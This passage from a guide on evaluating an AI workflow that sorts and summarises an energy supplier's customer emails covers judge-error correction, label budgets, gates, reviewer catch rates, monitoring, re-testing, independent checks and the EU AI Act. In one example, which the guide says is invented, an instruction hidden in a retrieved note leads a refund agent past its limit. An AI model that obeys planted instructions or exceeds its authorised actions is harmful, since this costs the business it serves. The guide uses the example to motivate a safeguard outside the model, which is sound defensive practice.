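| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| PPI++ | 0.7 | 1.5 |

At 20%, every method gains something from the judge, but at 2%, two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring it, and PPI++ is only slightly better. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that when the aim is to show that a failure rate is below a limit, the lower the true rate, the better the judge has to be to beat human labels alone. They also warn that their method may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest exact bounds instead.

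Researchers disagree about which correction is better. On real chatbot comparisons, Chen and colleagues found that the sensitivity and specificity formula gave ranges about three times as wide as those from PPI++. Lee and colleagues defend the formula because it still works when failures are more common in the human-graded set than in real use, a difference that biases prediction-powered inference. PPI++ is therefore better if the supplier's human-graded summaries are a random sample. If the supplier has added known failures to the sample, it needs the formula.

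### What the evalstats simulations found

The supplier may also want to compare two prompts for writing summaries. Arawjo tested how far judges can be trusted for such comparisons, using simulated data with no real difference. The roughly 3.7 million trials varied the sample size, the number of human labels, the type of score, and how biased and erratic the judge was. A statistical test should show a false difference 5% of the time. Tests corrected with prediction-powered inference stayed close to that rate, but tests on raw judge scores often did not.

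High agreement with people didn't prevent false differences. In one setting with pass-or-fail grades, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to them about 37% of the time. On five-point scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This may be because even a slight consistent bias looks statistically significant when a judge makes few random errors.

The paper also uses 860 real student essays on four topics, which six AI judges scored. The judges' average score agreed reasonably well with people's (kappa 0.66), but a standard test on the judges' scores found a clear difference between topics. Trained raters had also scored every essay, and their scores showed no significant difference. When the judges' scores were corrected using 30 human scores per topic, the difference disappeared. In 300 repeats with different essays chosen for human scoring, the corrected analysis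 reported a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as using the human scores alone.

Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies these corrections. Its 15-case minimum also applies to the human labels for each version compared, and the paper recommends at least 30. Even 30 is too few when failures are rare. If 2% of summaries are misleading, a random sample of 30 will contain none of them 55% of the time. If the judge matches every human label, the correction treats it as perfect, so Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction.

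The paper also gives a formula for how much a judge adds:

effective labels = human labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels ÷ all cases))

ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes human labels about 1.5 times as informative as they would be without the judge, and says a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. For the supplier's judge, ρ² is 0.23 when 2% of summaries fail, so 300 human labels are as informative as about 372 without the judge. If 20% failed, ρ² would be 0.67 and the same 300 labels would be as informative as about 700.

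### Whether 100 to 200 labels are worth it

Husain and Shankar advise labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure that needs a judge. Between 10 and 20% of these can go into the judge's prompt as examples. They suggest splitting the rest equally between a set for refining the judge and a set for one final test, each with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures if possible.

The lower figure of 100 labels is a little tight, because each set needs 60 labels, 30 passes and 30 failures, and 45% of 100 is only 45. Finding enough failures is harder. At a 2% failure rate, the team would have to read about 3,000 random summaries to find the 60 failures the two sets need. It could instead write misleading summaries on purpose, but those may be easier for the judge to catch than real ones.

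A final test of this size will expose a bad judge, but it is too small to correct the results for the judge's errors when failures are rare. Even if the judge passes all 50 good summaries in the test, its true rate of failing good summaries could still be 5.8%.

For a low-risk workflow, the advice therefore holds only if the team will use the judge repeatedly. Checking queues needs no judge. For a single decision about summaries, a person can grade 300 of them in two working days, and the result doesn't depend on how good a judge is. A judge is worthwhile when the supplier expects to test new prompts and models every few weeks, or to check live summaries in bulk.

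### Splitting a budget of human labels

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) counts the labels used to build, calibrate and choose a judge as one budget, which is sensible because the same people usually do all the grading. Labels used to tune a judge can't also measure its errors, and the same is true of test cases used to tune a prompt.

Suppose the supplier can collect at most 300 human labels and has 2,000 summaries, of which 2% are misleading. It could use 100 of the labels to tune the judge, hoping to raise its specificity from 95% to 99%.

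| How the supplier spends 300 labels | Equivalent number of human-graded cases |
|---|---|
| 300 random cases, no judge | 300 |
| 300 random cases, untuned judge | 372 |
| 100 on tuning, which works, and 200 random cases | 414 |
| 100 on tuning, which fails, and 200 random cases | 251 |

Tuning the judge is a poor bet for a single test, because it gains 42 cases if it works and loses 121 if it fails. But on the next test, all 300 labels can be used on random cases, and with the better judge they are equivalent to about 586 labels.

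When failures are rare, improving specificity helps more than improving sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% would make 300 labels worth only 389. Specificity is also easier to measure, because nearly every summary the team picks at random is good.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for splitting a budget between judge grades and more expensive, trusted labels when the judge grades cost a noticeable amount. For the supplier, the trusted labels are the human ones. The share of the estimate's variance that comes from having few human labels should equal the share of the budget spent on them. If the variance share is higher, the team should buy more human labels, and if it is lower, more judge grades. In the paper's study, 5% of the cases had trusted labels, when about 17% would have been best.

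If the supplier is making only one launch decision, it can reasonably use all its human grades on random cases. If it expects to test at least two more versions, it can use up to a third of the first batch of grades to tune the judge, starting with false alarms, and drop the judge if ρ² stays below 0.2. Each new version still needs its own random sample of human grades.

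## Limiting harm, sampling live output and re-testing after changes

The supplier wants no more than one gas message in 1,000 to go unread, and proving that by testing alone would take 2,995 realistic messages without a miss. A team that can't run that many tests can change the workflow instead, so that a mistake does less harm or fewer cases depend on the model.

### Limits outside the model

The surest way to limit harm is to remove the model's ability to cause it. The inbox model only has to choose a queue and write a summary, so the supplier can run it under an account that can't delete or close emails. Then nobody has to test how often it deletes emails. Telling the model in the prompt not to delete anything is much weaker, because it may not follow the instruction.

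If the workflow needs a risky action, the supplier can cap its size. In Srivastava's invented example, a customer-service agent can pay refunds, and in three of 20 tests an instruction hidden in a retrieved note leads it to request a refund above the limit. A separate program is then added to check every refund against the limit. The agent still makes the excessive requests, but none of 60 forced attempts goes through. Sixty tests without a failure only put an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate, but the program is ordinary code, so somebody can also inspect it.

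Caps also limit the harm from software faults. In the earlier harm table, the supplier's worst day came from a change that sent about 400 customers' emails to a closed queue. If the software handles emails in batches of 50 and stops when the number reaching open queues doesn't match the number received, the same fault affects at most 50 customers.

A cap on volume doesn't make each failure less harmful, though. If the supplier launches with 5% of its emails, a gas message will reach the model about once every 20 weeks instead of once a week, but mishandling it will be just as dangerous. Srivastava therefore doesn't consider a small pilot a sufficient restriction when the possible harm is grave.

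Making an action reversible helps only if someone reverses it in time. A log of every move lets staff restore a day of misfiled meter readings with one command, but by then it may be too late to act on a misfiled report of a gas leak.

That leaves fixed rules, such as sending any email that mentions gas to a trained person. This takes a lot of staff time at an energy supplier, because customers mention gas whenever they ask about a gas bill. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 weekly emails contain "gas" or a related word such as "fumes". Reading them at 20 seconds each would take three hours and 20 minutes a week.

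In return, the rule saves a lot of testing. The earlier phrase filter caught an estimated 80% of gas messages, so the model had to handle 598 test messages without a miss to show it could deal with the rest. If the wider rule catches 95%, the model can miss one in 50 of the remainder and still meet the target, and showing that takes only 149 test messages without a miss. The 95% also needs evidence. If it comes from finding the words in 95 of 100 past gas messages, the true share left to the model could be as high as 10%, which would double the number of tests to about 300.

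Under the supplier's target, a gas message counts as safe once a trained person has read it. This works only if that person, reading 600 emails that are nearly all about bills, recognises the one that reports a leak.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

The supplier can use a score instead of a keyword to decide which outputs a person should see. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, calls this a calibrated gate. In Tan's hypothetical example, a model summarises standard inspection records for manufactured parts. A good summary must have certain fields, with values in certain ranges, but only an engineer can confirm some of them. Engineers therefore review a sample of summaries, and their verdicts show how well the gate's score separates good summaries from bad ones. In use, the gate accepts summaries that score above a threshold and sends the others to an engineer.

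The gate has to meet one target for the failure rate among the summaries it admits and another for coverage, the share of all summaries it admits. Without a coverage target, a gate that admitted nothing would still meet the failure-rate target.

If the team fixes the threshold in advance and finds no bad summaries among those admitted, it needs the usual 299 admitted summaries to rule out a 1% failure rate and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Rejected summaries don't count towards these numbers, so the engineers have to review more in total. If the threshold admits 70% of summaries, they would review about 427 to get 299 admitted ones, or about 4,280 to get 2,995.

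Coverage is also an estimate. If the gate admits 299 of 427 summaries, its true coverage could be as low as 66%. To be 95% confident in both claims at once, the team can allow each a 2.5% risk of being wrong, which raises the number of admitted cases needed from 299 to 368 and the total number of summaries to about 526.

Choosing the threshold from the same sample invalidates this calculation, for the same reason that tuning a prompt on the test cases does. The result applies only to the model version and kind of records sampled, and it doesn't show that any particular summary is right.

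For the supplier's email summaries, a gate with 70% coverage would send 600 summaries a week to review. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 30 hours, but the whole workflow saves only 20. A quicker fallback is to show no summary for those emails, so that staff read the originals.

How many cases a gate must send to people depends on how well its score identifies the ones the system got wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. In the supplier's inbox, that difference would be 192 emails a week.

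A gate also admits the easy cases, which makes it look better than it is. Tan shows that it is sure to improve on the old process only if people's error rate on those same cases is higher than the gate's failure rate plus the rate at which outputs satisfy the written checklist but are still wrong. If those two rates are 1% and 0.5%, people's error rate must be above 1.5%. The gate is then an improvement if staff used to get 2% of the easy summaries wrong, but the supplier can't claim that it is if they got 1% wrong.

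### How often reviewers catch mistakes

A person reviews every rejected case, so the quality of that review limits how safe the gate is. Tan points out that a recorded approval shows that an authorised person accepted the output, not that it is correct. Researchers have measured the difference between approval and correctness by planting errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

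Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. An obvious failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure and one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though both groups are small. Time spent was the clearest sign of a good review. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

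Noticing an error doesn't always lead to a correction. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong, barely more than the 17% when it was right.

Reviewers can be more deferential when they believe an AI produced the work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, 1,300 teachers took part, and the unfairness that remained after they reviewed harsh marks was 22% larger when the marks had the AI label. The label made no significant difference for lenient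 marks.

Expertise helps but doesn't solve the problem. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from a simulated AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. On those 12, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

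People miss many errors in human work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites one trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which short training improved reviewers only modestly.

Studies of errors that the AI made by itself are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, and overseeing cardiologists usually identified them. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the passage, but the least experienced did not. The second result rests on a single error, and such studies can count only the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

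Most of the planted-error experiments also made errors far more common than in a good workflow, which probably helped the reviewers catch them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed more targets as the targets became rarer. In one of its studies, people missed over half the targets when one case in ten was a target. Real leaks are much rarer than that among the supplier's emails that mention gas, at one in 600.

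Adding reviewers helps only if the supplier combines their answers sensibly. If three people each independently miss 60% of targets, a majority vote misses 65%. Acting whenever any one of them raises a concern misses only 22%, but causes more false alarms.

### Testing the supplier's own reviewers

These catch rates vary too much for the supplier to use someone else's, so it has to plant errors and measure its own rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the AI less often over time, and rotating people between tasks.

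Suppose someone outside the project team plants five gas reports a week among the 600 emails, with a hidden marker so that nobody sends out an engineer. After 12 weeks the reviewers have seen 60 of them. If they caught every one within 15 minutes, the upper bound on their miss rate is 4.9%. Their real miss rate may be higher than in the test, because planting five a week makes gas reports six times as common.

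So reviewers alone can't meet a target of one in 1,000. A wider keyword rule sends more gas messages to a person, but it also sends more billing emails, which make the gas messages harder to spot. The supplier can reduce that problem by keeping two lists. Emails with explicit phrases such as "smell gas" go straight to the emergency desk, where a large share of messages are real gas reports, and only the vaguer ones join the long list.

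Srivastava also proposes that the supplier measure false interventions, workload and how quickly reviewers pass a problem on. A review does not count as a safeguard if the reviewer has no power to block or reverse the action, however skilled the reviewer is.

Thorough review takes time, even when an AI does it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs containing planted errors and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It caught none of the errors without look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

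The same experiment gives a way to decide when a full check is worthwhile. Under its assumptions, checking every line of a brief took 27 minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so full checking saved time when more than 4.5% of briefs (27 ÷ 600) had an error. The supplier's reviewers take three minutes to check a summary. If staff need 30 minutes to put right a misleading one, checking every summary saves time only when more than 10% are misleading, or 20% if reviewers catch half of them. At a true rate of 2%, the supplier is better off reviewing a sample, unless the harm to customers justifies the extra hours.

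### Sampling live output

In live sampling, a program picks a random sample of real outputs each week for a person to grade. Suppose the supplier checks whether 60 emails a week were sent to the right queue, which takes about an hour. After five weeks it has checked 300 emails, and if all of them were sent to the right queue, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1%.

That bound holds only if the workflow stayed the same for all five weeks. If the team changed the prompt after week three, only the last 120 cases come from the current version, and they give an upper bound of 2.5%. The bound also doesn't cover a change in the mix of emails, such as one caused by a January storm.

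As with the launch test, even a good workflow will often have a failure or two in 300 cases. Two failures raise the upper bound to about 2.1%, well above the manager's 1.2% limit. The supplier should therefore rely on its launch test to show that the limit holds and use the weekly sample mainly to notice when something has gone wrong.

Sixty emails are enough to notice a common fault. If 5% of emails start going to the wrong queue, the week's sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a fault that affects 1%, the chance is 45%. The sample will rarely include a gas message, so the supplier should also review every email that reached the emergency desk and every one that staff moved there from another queue.

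The software can count the misfiled emails that staff move, at no extra cost. If the supplier has only a few hours for review, it should therefore use them to check summaries.

The team also needs to decide beforehand how it will respond to a failure. Srivastava's suggested defaults are to stop the system after a grave harm, fix the cause after repeated near misses, and tell a more senior person when reviewers can't keep up. If a gas message sat unread all weekend, the team should stop the system even if the week's average is excellent.

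### A stopping rule for weekly checks

Suppose the supplier raises an alarm whenever three or more of the week's 60 emails are in the wrong queue. If the true error rate is exactly 1.2%, this happens by chance in 3.6% of weeks, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of weekly checks is 85%.

Sequential methods allow for repeated looking. One of the oldest is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for wartime inspection. Like Kaur's approval rule, it multiplies likelihood ratios, but it also says when to stop. To tell a failure rate of 1.2% from one of 3.6%, the supplier can keep a running score:

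1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each correctly sorted email, multiply it by 0.9757, which is 0.964 ÷ 0.988. After each misfiled one, multiply it by 3, which is 3.6 ÷ 1.2.
3. If the score reaches 20, stop and investigate.
4. If it falls to 0.05, record that there is no sign of a threefold rise, and start again at 1.

Four failures among the first 60 emails are enough to raise the alarm, and 122 clean emails in a row bring the score down to 0.05. If the true failure rate is 1.2% or lower, each run has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often anyone checks the score. At a true rate of 0.5%, that chance is about 0.1%. If the true rate is 3.6%, the alarm takes about three weeks on average to go off, and there is at most a 5% chance that the score falls to 0.05 first.

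The 5% applies to each run, so false alarms can still add up over a year if the workflow operates at its limit. The rule is also slow to detect a small rise, such as from 1.2% to 2%. To detect that sooner, the supplier would have to review more emails.

### Comparing versions after a change

When the team changes the model, the prompt or the data, it should run the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose it keeps 200 difficult emails for this purpose. If the old version fails on 10 of them and the new one fails on 16, the new version looks clearly worse.

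| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 178 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 4 |

Only the 18 emails whose result changed help show which version is better, because both versions pass or both fail on the other 182. Of those 18, 12 now fail and 6 now pass. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Eighteen tosses split 12 to 6, or more unevenly, about 24% of the time. That 24% is the two-sided p-value from an exact version of McNemar's test, and it is far above the usual 5% cutoff. With 18 changes, the split would have to be at least 14 to 4 to fall below the cutoff.

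So we can't tell from this test set whether the new version is worse or just as good. The results are compatible with its failure rate being anywhere from about one percentage point lower to about seven points higher than the old version's.

The team should still read the 12 new failures. If nine of them are about moving home, the team has found a fault it can fix. It should also run the old version a second time, because a model can give different answers to the same email, so some of the 18 changes may be random.

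A test set large enough to approve one version may be much too small to detect a slight improvement in the next. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for one version takes 299 cases with no failures. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 cases for each version with a one-sided test at the 5% level, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

Kaur's figures assume that each version is tested on separate cases. Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed. In the best case, where the new version fixes half of the old failures and causes no new ones, about 1,350 cases are enough. Real changes usually cause some new failures too, which raises the number.

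For most office workflows, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether the new version still meets its limit than whether it beats the old one. The supplier can use the 200 shared emails to look for new faults and a fresh random sample to check the 1.2%.

### When evidence expires

Srivastava proposes keeping a register of evidence. Each entry records the exact model, prompt, data and safeguards behind a result, the parts of the workflow the result depends on, and a date for reviewing it. When something changes, the register shows which results are affected.

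A major change to a part that the evidence critically depends on cancels the evidence. A minor change to such a part requires a re-test, and a tiny change requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. The response is milder when the evidence depends less on the changed part. Evidence waiting for a re-test can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more to do. If an evidence entry doesn't list what it depends on, anything more than a tiny change requires a re-test.

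The "tiny" category works poorly for language models, because a short edit to a prompt can change the answers to unrelated emails. The supplier should therefore treat every prompt edit as at least minor. The rules for the inbox might look like this.

| What changed | What to do again |
|---|---|
| Any wording in the prompt | The 200 shared emails and all the gas test messages |
| A new queue, or a rewritten prompt | The same, plus a fresh random sample against the 1.2% limit |
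| The model or its version | All of the above, plus the gate's calibration and the AI judge's error rates |
| The phrase filter | The proof that listed phrases reach emergency staff, and gas messages without those phrases |
| The software that moves emails | One test email to every queue, and a check that the batch limit still stops a fault |
| The mix of emails, such as after a price rise | New cases of the types that have grown, and a reweighted failure rate |
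| The reviewers, their hours or their workload | Planted gas reports |
| Nothing, for three months | A fresh random sample and another look at the harm ratings |

The gas messages appear so often because, once somebody has written them, they cost very little to run again.

These rules work only if the supplier knows that something has changed. Vendors sometimes upgrade a model without asking, as happened with the model behind MagicSchool's AI judge. The supplier should lock the model version in its contract or settings where it can, and otherwise run the shared emails every week.

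The table includes the last row because customers and staff change even when the software doesn't. Srivastava's approvals last between 90 days and a year, depending on the monitoring tier, and never longer than the evidence they are based on. The supplier's claim about misfiled emails covered three months, so it would naturally lapse at the end of that period.

Srivastava's scheme doesn't cover a long series of small changes, each too minor to cancel anything on its own, and leaves organisations to set their own limit. The supplier could compare each new version with the last one it tested in full, instead of with last week's, and repeat the full test after every tenth change.

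## Deciding when someone independent should check

The supplier's project team decided what counts as a failure, which emails to test and how to grade them. It also wants to launch, and even an honest team tends to settle doubtful cases in its own favour. Independent assurance is a check by people who did not build the workflow and do not gain from its approval. They may work for the same organisation or a different one.

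### Degrees of independence

| Who checks | What they are good at finding | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Crude faults, such as a closed queue that is still in the prompt | Mistakes in their own assumptions |
| A colleague outside the team | Unclear pass rules, wrong grades, slips in arithmetic | Faults that take specialist knowledge to see |
| A separate internal function, such as risk or internal audit | Failed attempts left out of the record, missing evidence, gaps in responsibility | Assumptions that the whole organisation shares |
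| An outside firm | Those shared assumptions, and faults it has seen at other clients | Local detail, and anything the client doesn't show it |
| A body that the state has accredited or appointed | Failure to meet a published requirement | Harms that the requirement doesn't cover |

These are only tendencies, and a careful builder can do better than a careless auditor. The easiest improvement is to ask a colleague from another team, who doesn't know which answers the prompt was written to produce. But that colleague may not want to delay a friend's project and usually can't stop it. A separate internal review team can stop a project if the team reports to someone other than the project's manager. Bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for review by people with the skill, standing and motive to object.

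Outside firms can also bring different methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, notes that an assessor using a different testing method can show whether a safety conclusion still holds, and that some assessors mainly supply expertise the developer lacks. Its report is about the most advanced models, but both points apply to an inbox. For example, an assessor learns more by writing new gas messages than by rerunning the team's.

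Some assessors look beyond test results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype method tried on a document-tagging tool much like the supplier's workflow and on a tool for allocating housing. The assessor maps who is responsible for what at each stage, interviews those people, and rates both the process and its results against a list of good practices. At the supplier, the assessor might learn from an interview that nobody reads the emergency queue on Sundays, which test emails would not show.

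Accreditation is a check on the organisation that does the checking. In the UK, the national accreditation service, UKAS, confirms that an organisation can test or certify competently and impartially. The company being assessed usually still pays the accredited firm.

### What the checker should do

The checker should start with the definition of failure, because every later number depends on it. Suppose a customer emails to dispute a bill and mentions in the last line that the hall has smelled odd since the engineer's visit. The team files each email by its main subject, so it grades "billing" as correct. Somebody from the emergency desk would call that a dangerous miss. If the checker agrees, the team has to regrade its whole evaluation set.

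The checker then draws fresh cases. Grading 100 random emails takes less than two hours and can expose a badly overstated result. If the workflow misfiles 1.2% of emails, which is the manager's limit, the checker will find four or more errors in the 100 only 3% of the time. If it misfiles 5%, the checker will find that many 74% of the time. For messages about gas, the checker can write 50 without looking at the team's. If the workflow misses one in 20 messages of that kind, there is a 92% chance that it will miss at least one of the 50.

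Regrading a sample of the team's own cases shows whether the grades are right. Suppose the team used the plan that allows two failures in 523 emails and reported two. The checker regrades 100 of the 521 passes and finds one that should have been a failure. The workflow now has three failures, which is more than the plan allows, so it doesn't pass.

Even if the checker finds no wrong grades in the 100 passes, there could still be 13 among the other 421. When one wrong grade would change the decision, as it would here, the checker should regrade all 521 passes, which takes a little under nine hours.

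Finally, the checker recomputes the bounds from the raw results instead of the team's percentages. This takes minutes, but the checker also has to ask what the team counted as a case, because 600 gas messages that are variations on 60 originals are not 600 independent cases. The checker should also ask how many versions of the workflow failed before this one passed.

It is better for the checker to run the only launch test, on the held-back set, than for the team to pass the test first and the checker to repeat it in full. Requiring two passes rejects many good workflows. One that misfiles only 0.5% of emails has a 51% chance of passing the 523-email plan once and a 26% chance of passing it twice. Having the checker run the test adds hardly any work, since somebody has to grade those emails anyway.

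### Five reasons to ask for one

An independent check is worth having if any of the following applies. These are rules of thumb, and nobody has tested whether they pick out the right workflows.

| Reason | In the inbox | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| A failure could do grave or irreversible harm | A report of a gas smell goes unread | A safety function that can block the launch, with somebody who handles gas emergencies |
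| The people affected can't contest the result | Customers never see the summary or the queue | Someone from the complaints team |
| The builder gains from approval | A contractor is paid when the workflow goes live | Anyone whose pay doesn't depend on it |
| Others can't reproduce the evidence | The team kept its score but not the outputs | A colleague, who reruns the test from the start |
| Outsiders will rely on the result | The supplier sells the workflow to other energy companies | An outside firm |

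The first reason matters most for the inbox, and it applies however rarely the failure happens. The supplier shouldn't launch until someone with the power to block the launch has tried to get messages about gas leaks past both the model and the phrase filter. That person needs to know how people describe a leak, which matters more than knowing how language models work.

The second is easy to overlook because no customer will complain about it directly. Someone whose email about an unaffordable bill went to the wrong queue knows only that nobody replied. They can complain about the delay but not about the model misreading their email, so the supplier may never trace the complaint to the workflow.

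Almost every builder gains something from approval, even if it is only being able to finish the project. That alone justifies asking a colleague to spend an afternoon checking the workflow, but not paying an auditor. A bonus or payment tied to the launch date is a stronger reason for an independent check, though the supplier could also remove that incentive by paying for the work whatever the test shows.

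Evidence that nobody can reproduce needs to be fixed before anyone reviews it. If the vendor has replaced the model since the original test, the result can't be repeated, and the supplier needs a new test, regardless of who runs it.

The operations manager can look at the emails directly, but another energy company buying the workflow would have only the supplier's word. Even an outside report would cover only the supplier's inbox, and the buyer's customers may write about different things.

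The inbox would need very little of this without the gas messages. A furniture shop with a similar workflow for delivery questions could ask a colleague to grade the held-back set and read the pass rule, which would take about a day.

### How the EU's AI Act decides what is high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system's legal class depends on the intended purpose its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents, not on the harm rating a team gives it. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

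A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs approval from an outside body. A lift is one example. The second covers particular uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
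- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Being used in one of these areas isn't enough to make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treats the list of uses as exhaustive. For example, the list includes software that sorts emergency patients by priority but not software that books medical appointments.

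A provider can also claim an exception under Article 6(3) if a listed system does only minor work. The system needs to meet only one of four conditions. The draft guidelines give examples of systems that meet each condition and systems that don't.

| Exception | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to a decision |
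| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions a benefits officer needs | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. A company also can't split a system into modules and exempt each one if the modules together materially influence a decision about someone.

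A listed system that profiles people can't qualify for any of the exceptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting their behaviour is. In one of the draft's examples, a tool compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns, which might qualify for the third exception. But the tool stays high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

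In the Commission's view, keeping a person in charge doesn't take a system off the list, because a human reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't exempt a system just by requiring somebody to approve its output. This is stricter than the FDA draft described earlier, in which independent checks on the same decision can lower the overall risk. The stricter rule seems sensible given how many planted errors reviewers miss.

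The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so the examples could still change.

### Where the inbox would fall

The Act wouldn't normally apply to a supplier with only British customers, so suppose this one also sells gas in Ireland. Most of its workflow is far from any listed use, but the gas messages bring it close to two of them.

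One is a safety component in the supply of gas. Under the draft, this applies only to companies that a member state has formally identified as critical. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component. A tool meant only to make a service more efficient does not have a safety function. However, the definition still includes a component whose failure endangers people, so it may cover a model that can lose a gas report. The supplier could answer that customers can phone an emergency line that works without the model. In the draft, a tool for predicting pipeline maintenance stays off the list partly because separate safety systems keep working.

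The other is classifying emergency calls. The draft counts text messages as calls, and it treats a system that spots life-threatening calls in a queue and alerts a human call-taker as high-risk. But it draws on a definition of emergency communication as contact with an officially recognised emergency answering point, and a customer-service inbox isn't one. If the supplier sold the same software to a gas emergency centre to rank incoming reports, the system would probably be high-risk.

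If the inbox did come under either use, the exception for narrow procedural tasks would be hard to claim. Separating meter readings from tariff questions is procedural, and the Act gives sorting documents into categories as an example, but deciding that a message is an emergency is a judgement about urgency.

The supplier should therefore get legal advice on the emergency queue, record its reasoning, and review it whenever the purpose changes. The European Commission notes that a company that changes a general product's purpose to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. Even if the inbox is not on the list, losing a gas message is just as dangerous, so the supplier still needs its independent check.

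### Who assesses a high-risk system, and from when

Article 43 of the Act lets providers of high-risk systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess themselves, without approval from an outside body. They check their own quality management system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, then sign a declaration that the system complies.

A provider of a listed biometric system can assess itself only if it follows official standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The European Union confirms in its 2026 amendments that biometrics is currently the only Annex III area in which these bodies have a role.

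Regulated products, including many medical devices, keep the outside approval they already needed, with the AI requirements added. Machinery was in this group until the 2026 amendments moved it to its own set of rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements.

The provider also decides for itself whether to claim an Article 6(3) exception. The draft guidelines require it to write down the system's purpose, the exception it relies on and why the system does no profiling, and to register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for this assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. This gives providers a reason to be careful, but authorities check only after launch and may not check at all.

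The EU AI Act's rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A workflow that gets a new model every few months may soon lose this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

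Late standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Until those exist, a company that assesses itself has to work out on its own much of what "accurate enough" means.

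### Canada and Colorado

Canada ties outside review more directly to harm. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments use a questionnaire to place each system at one of four impact levels, from level I (brief, reversible effects) to level IV (permanent effects).

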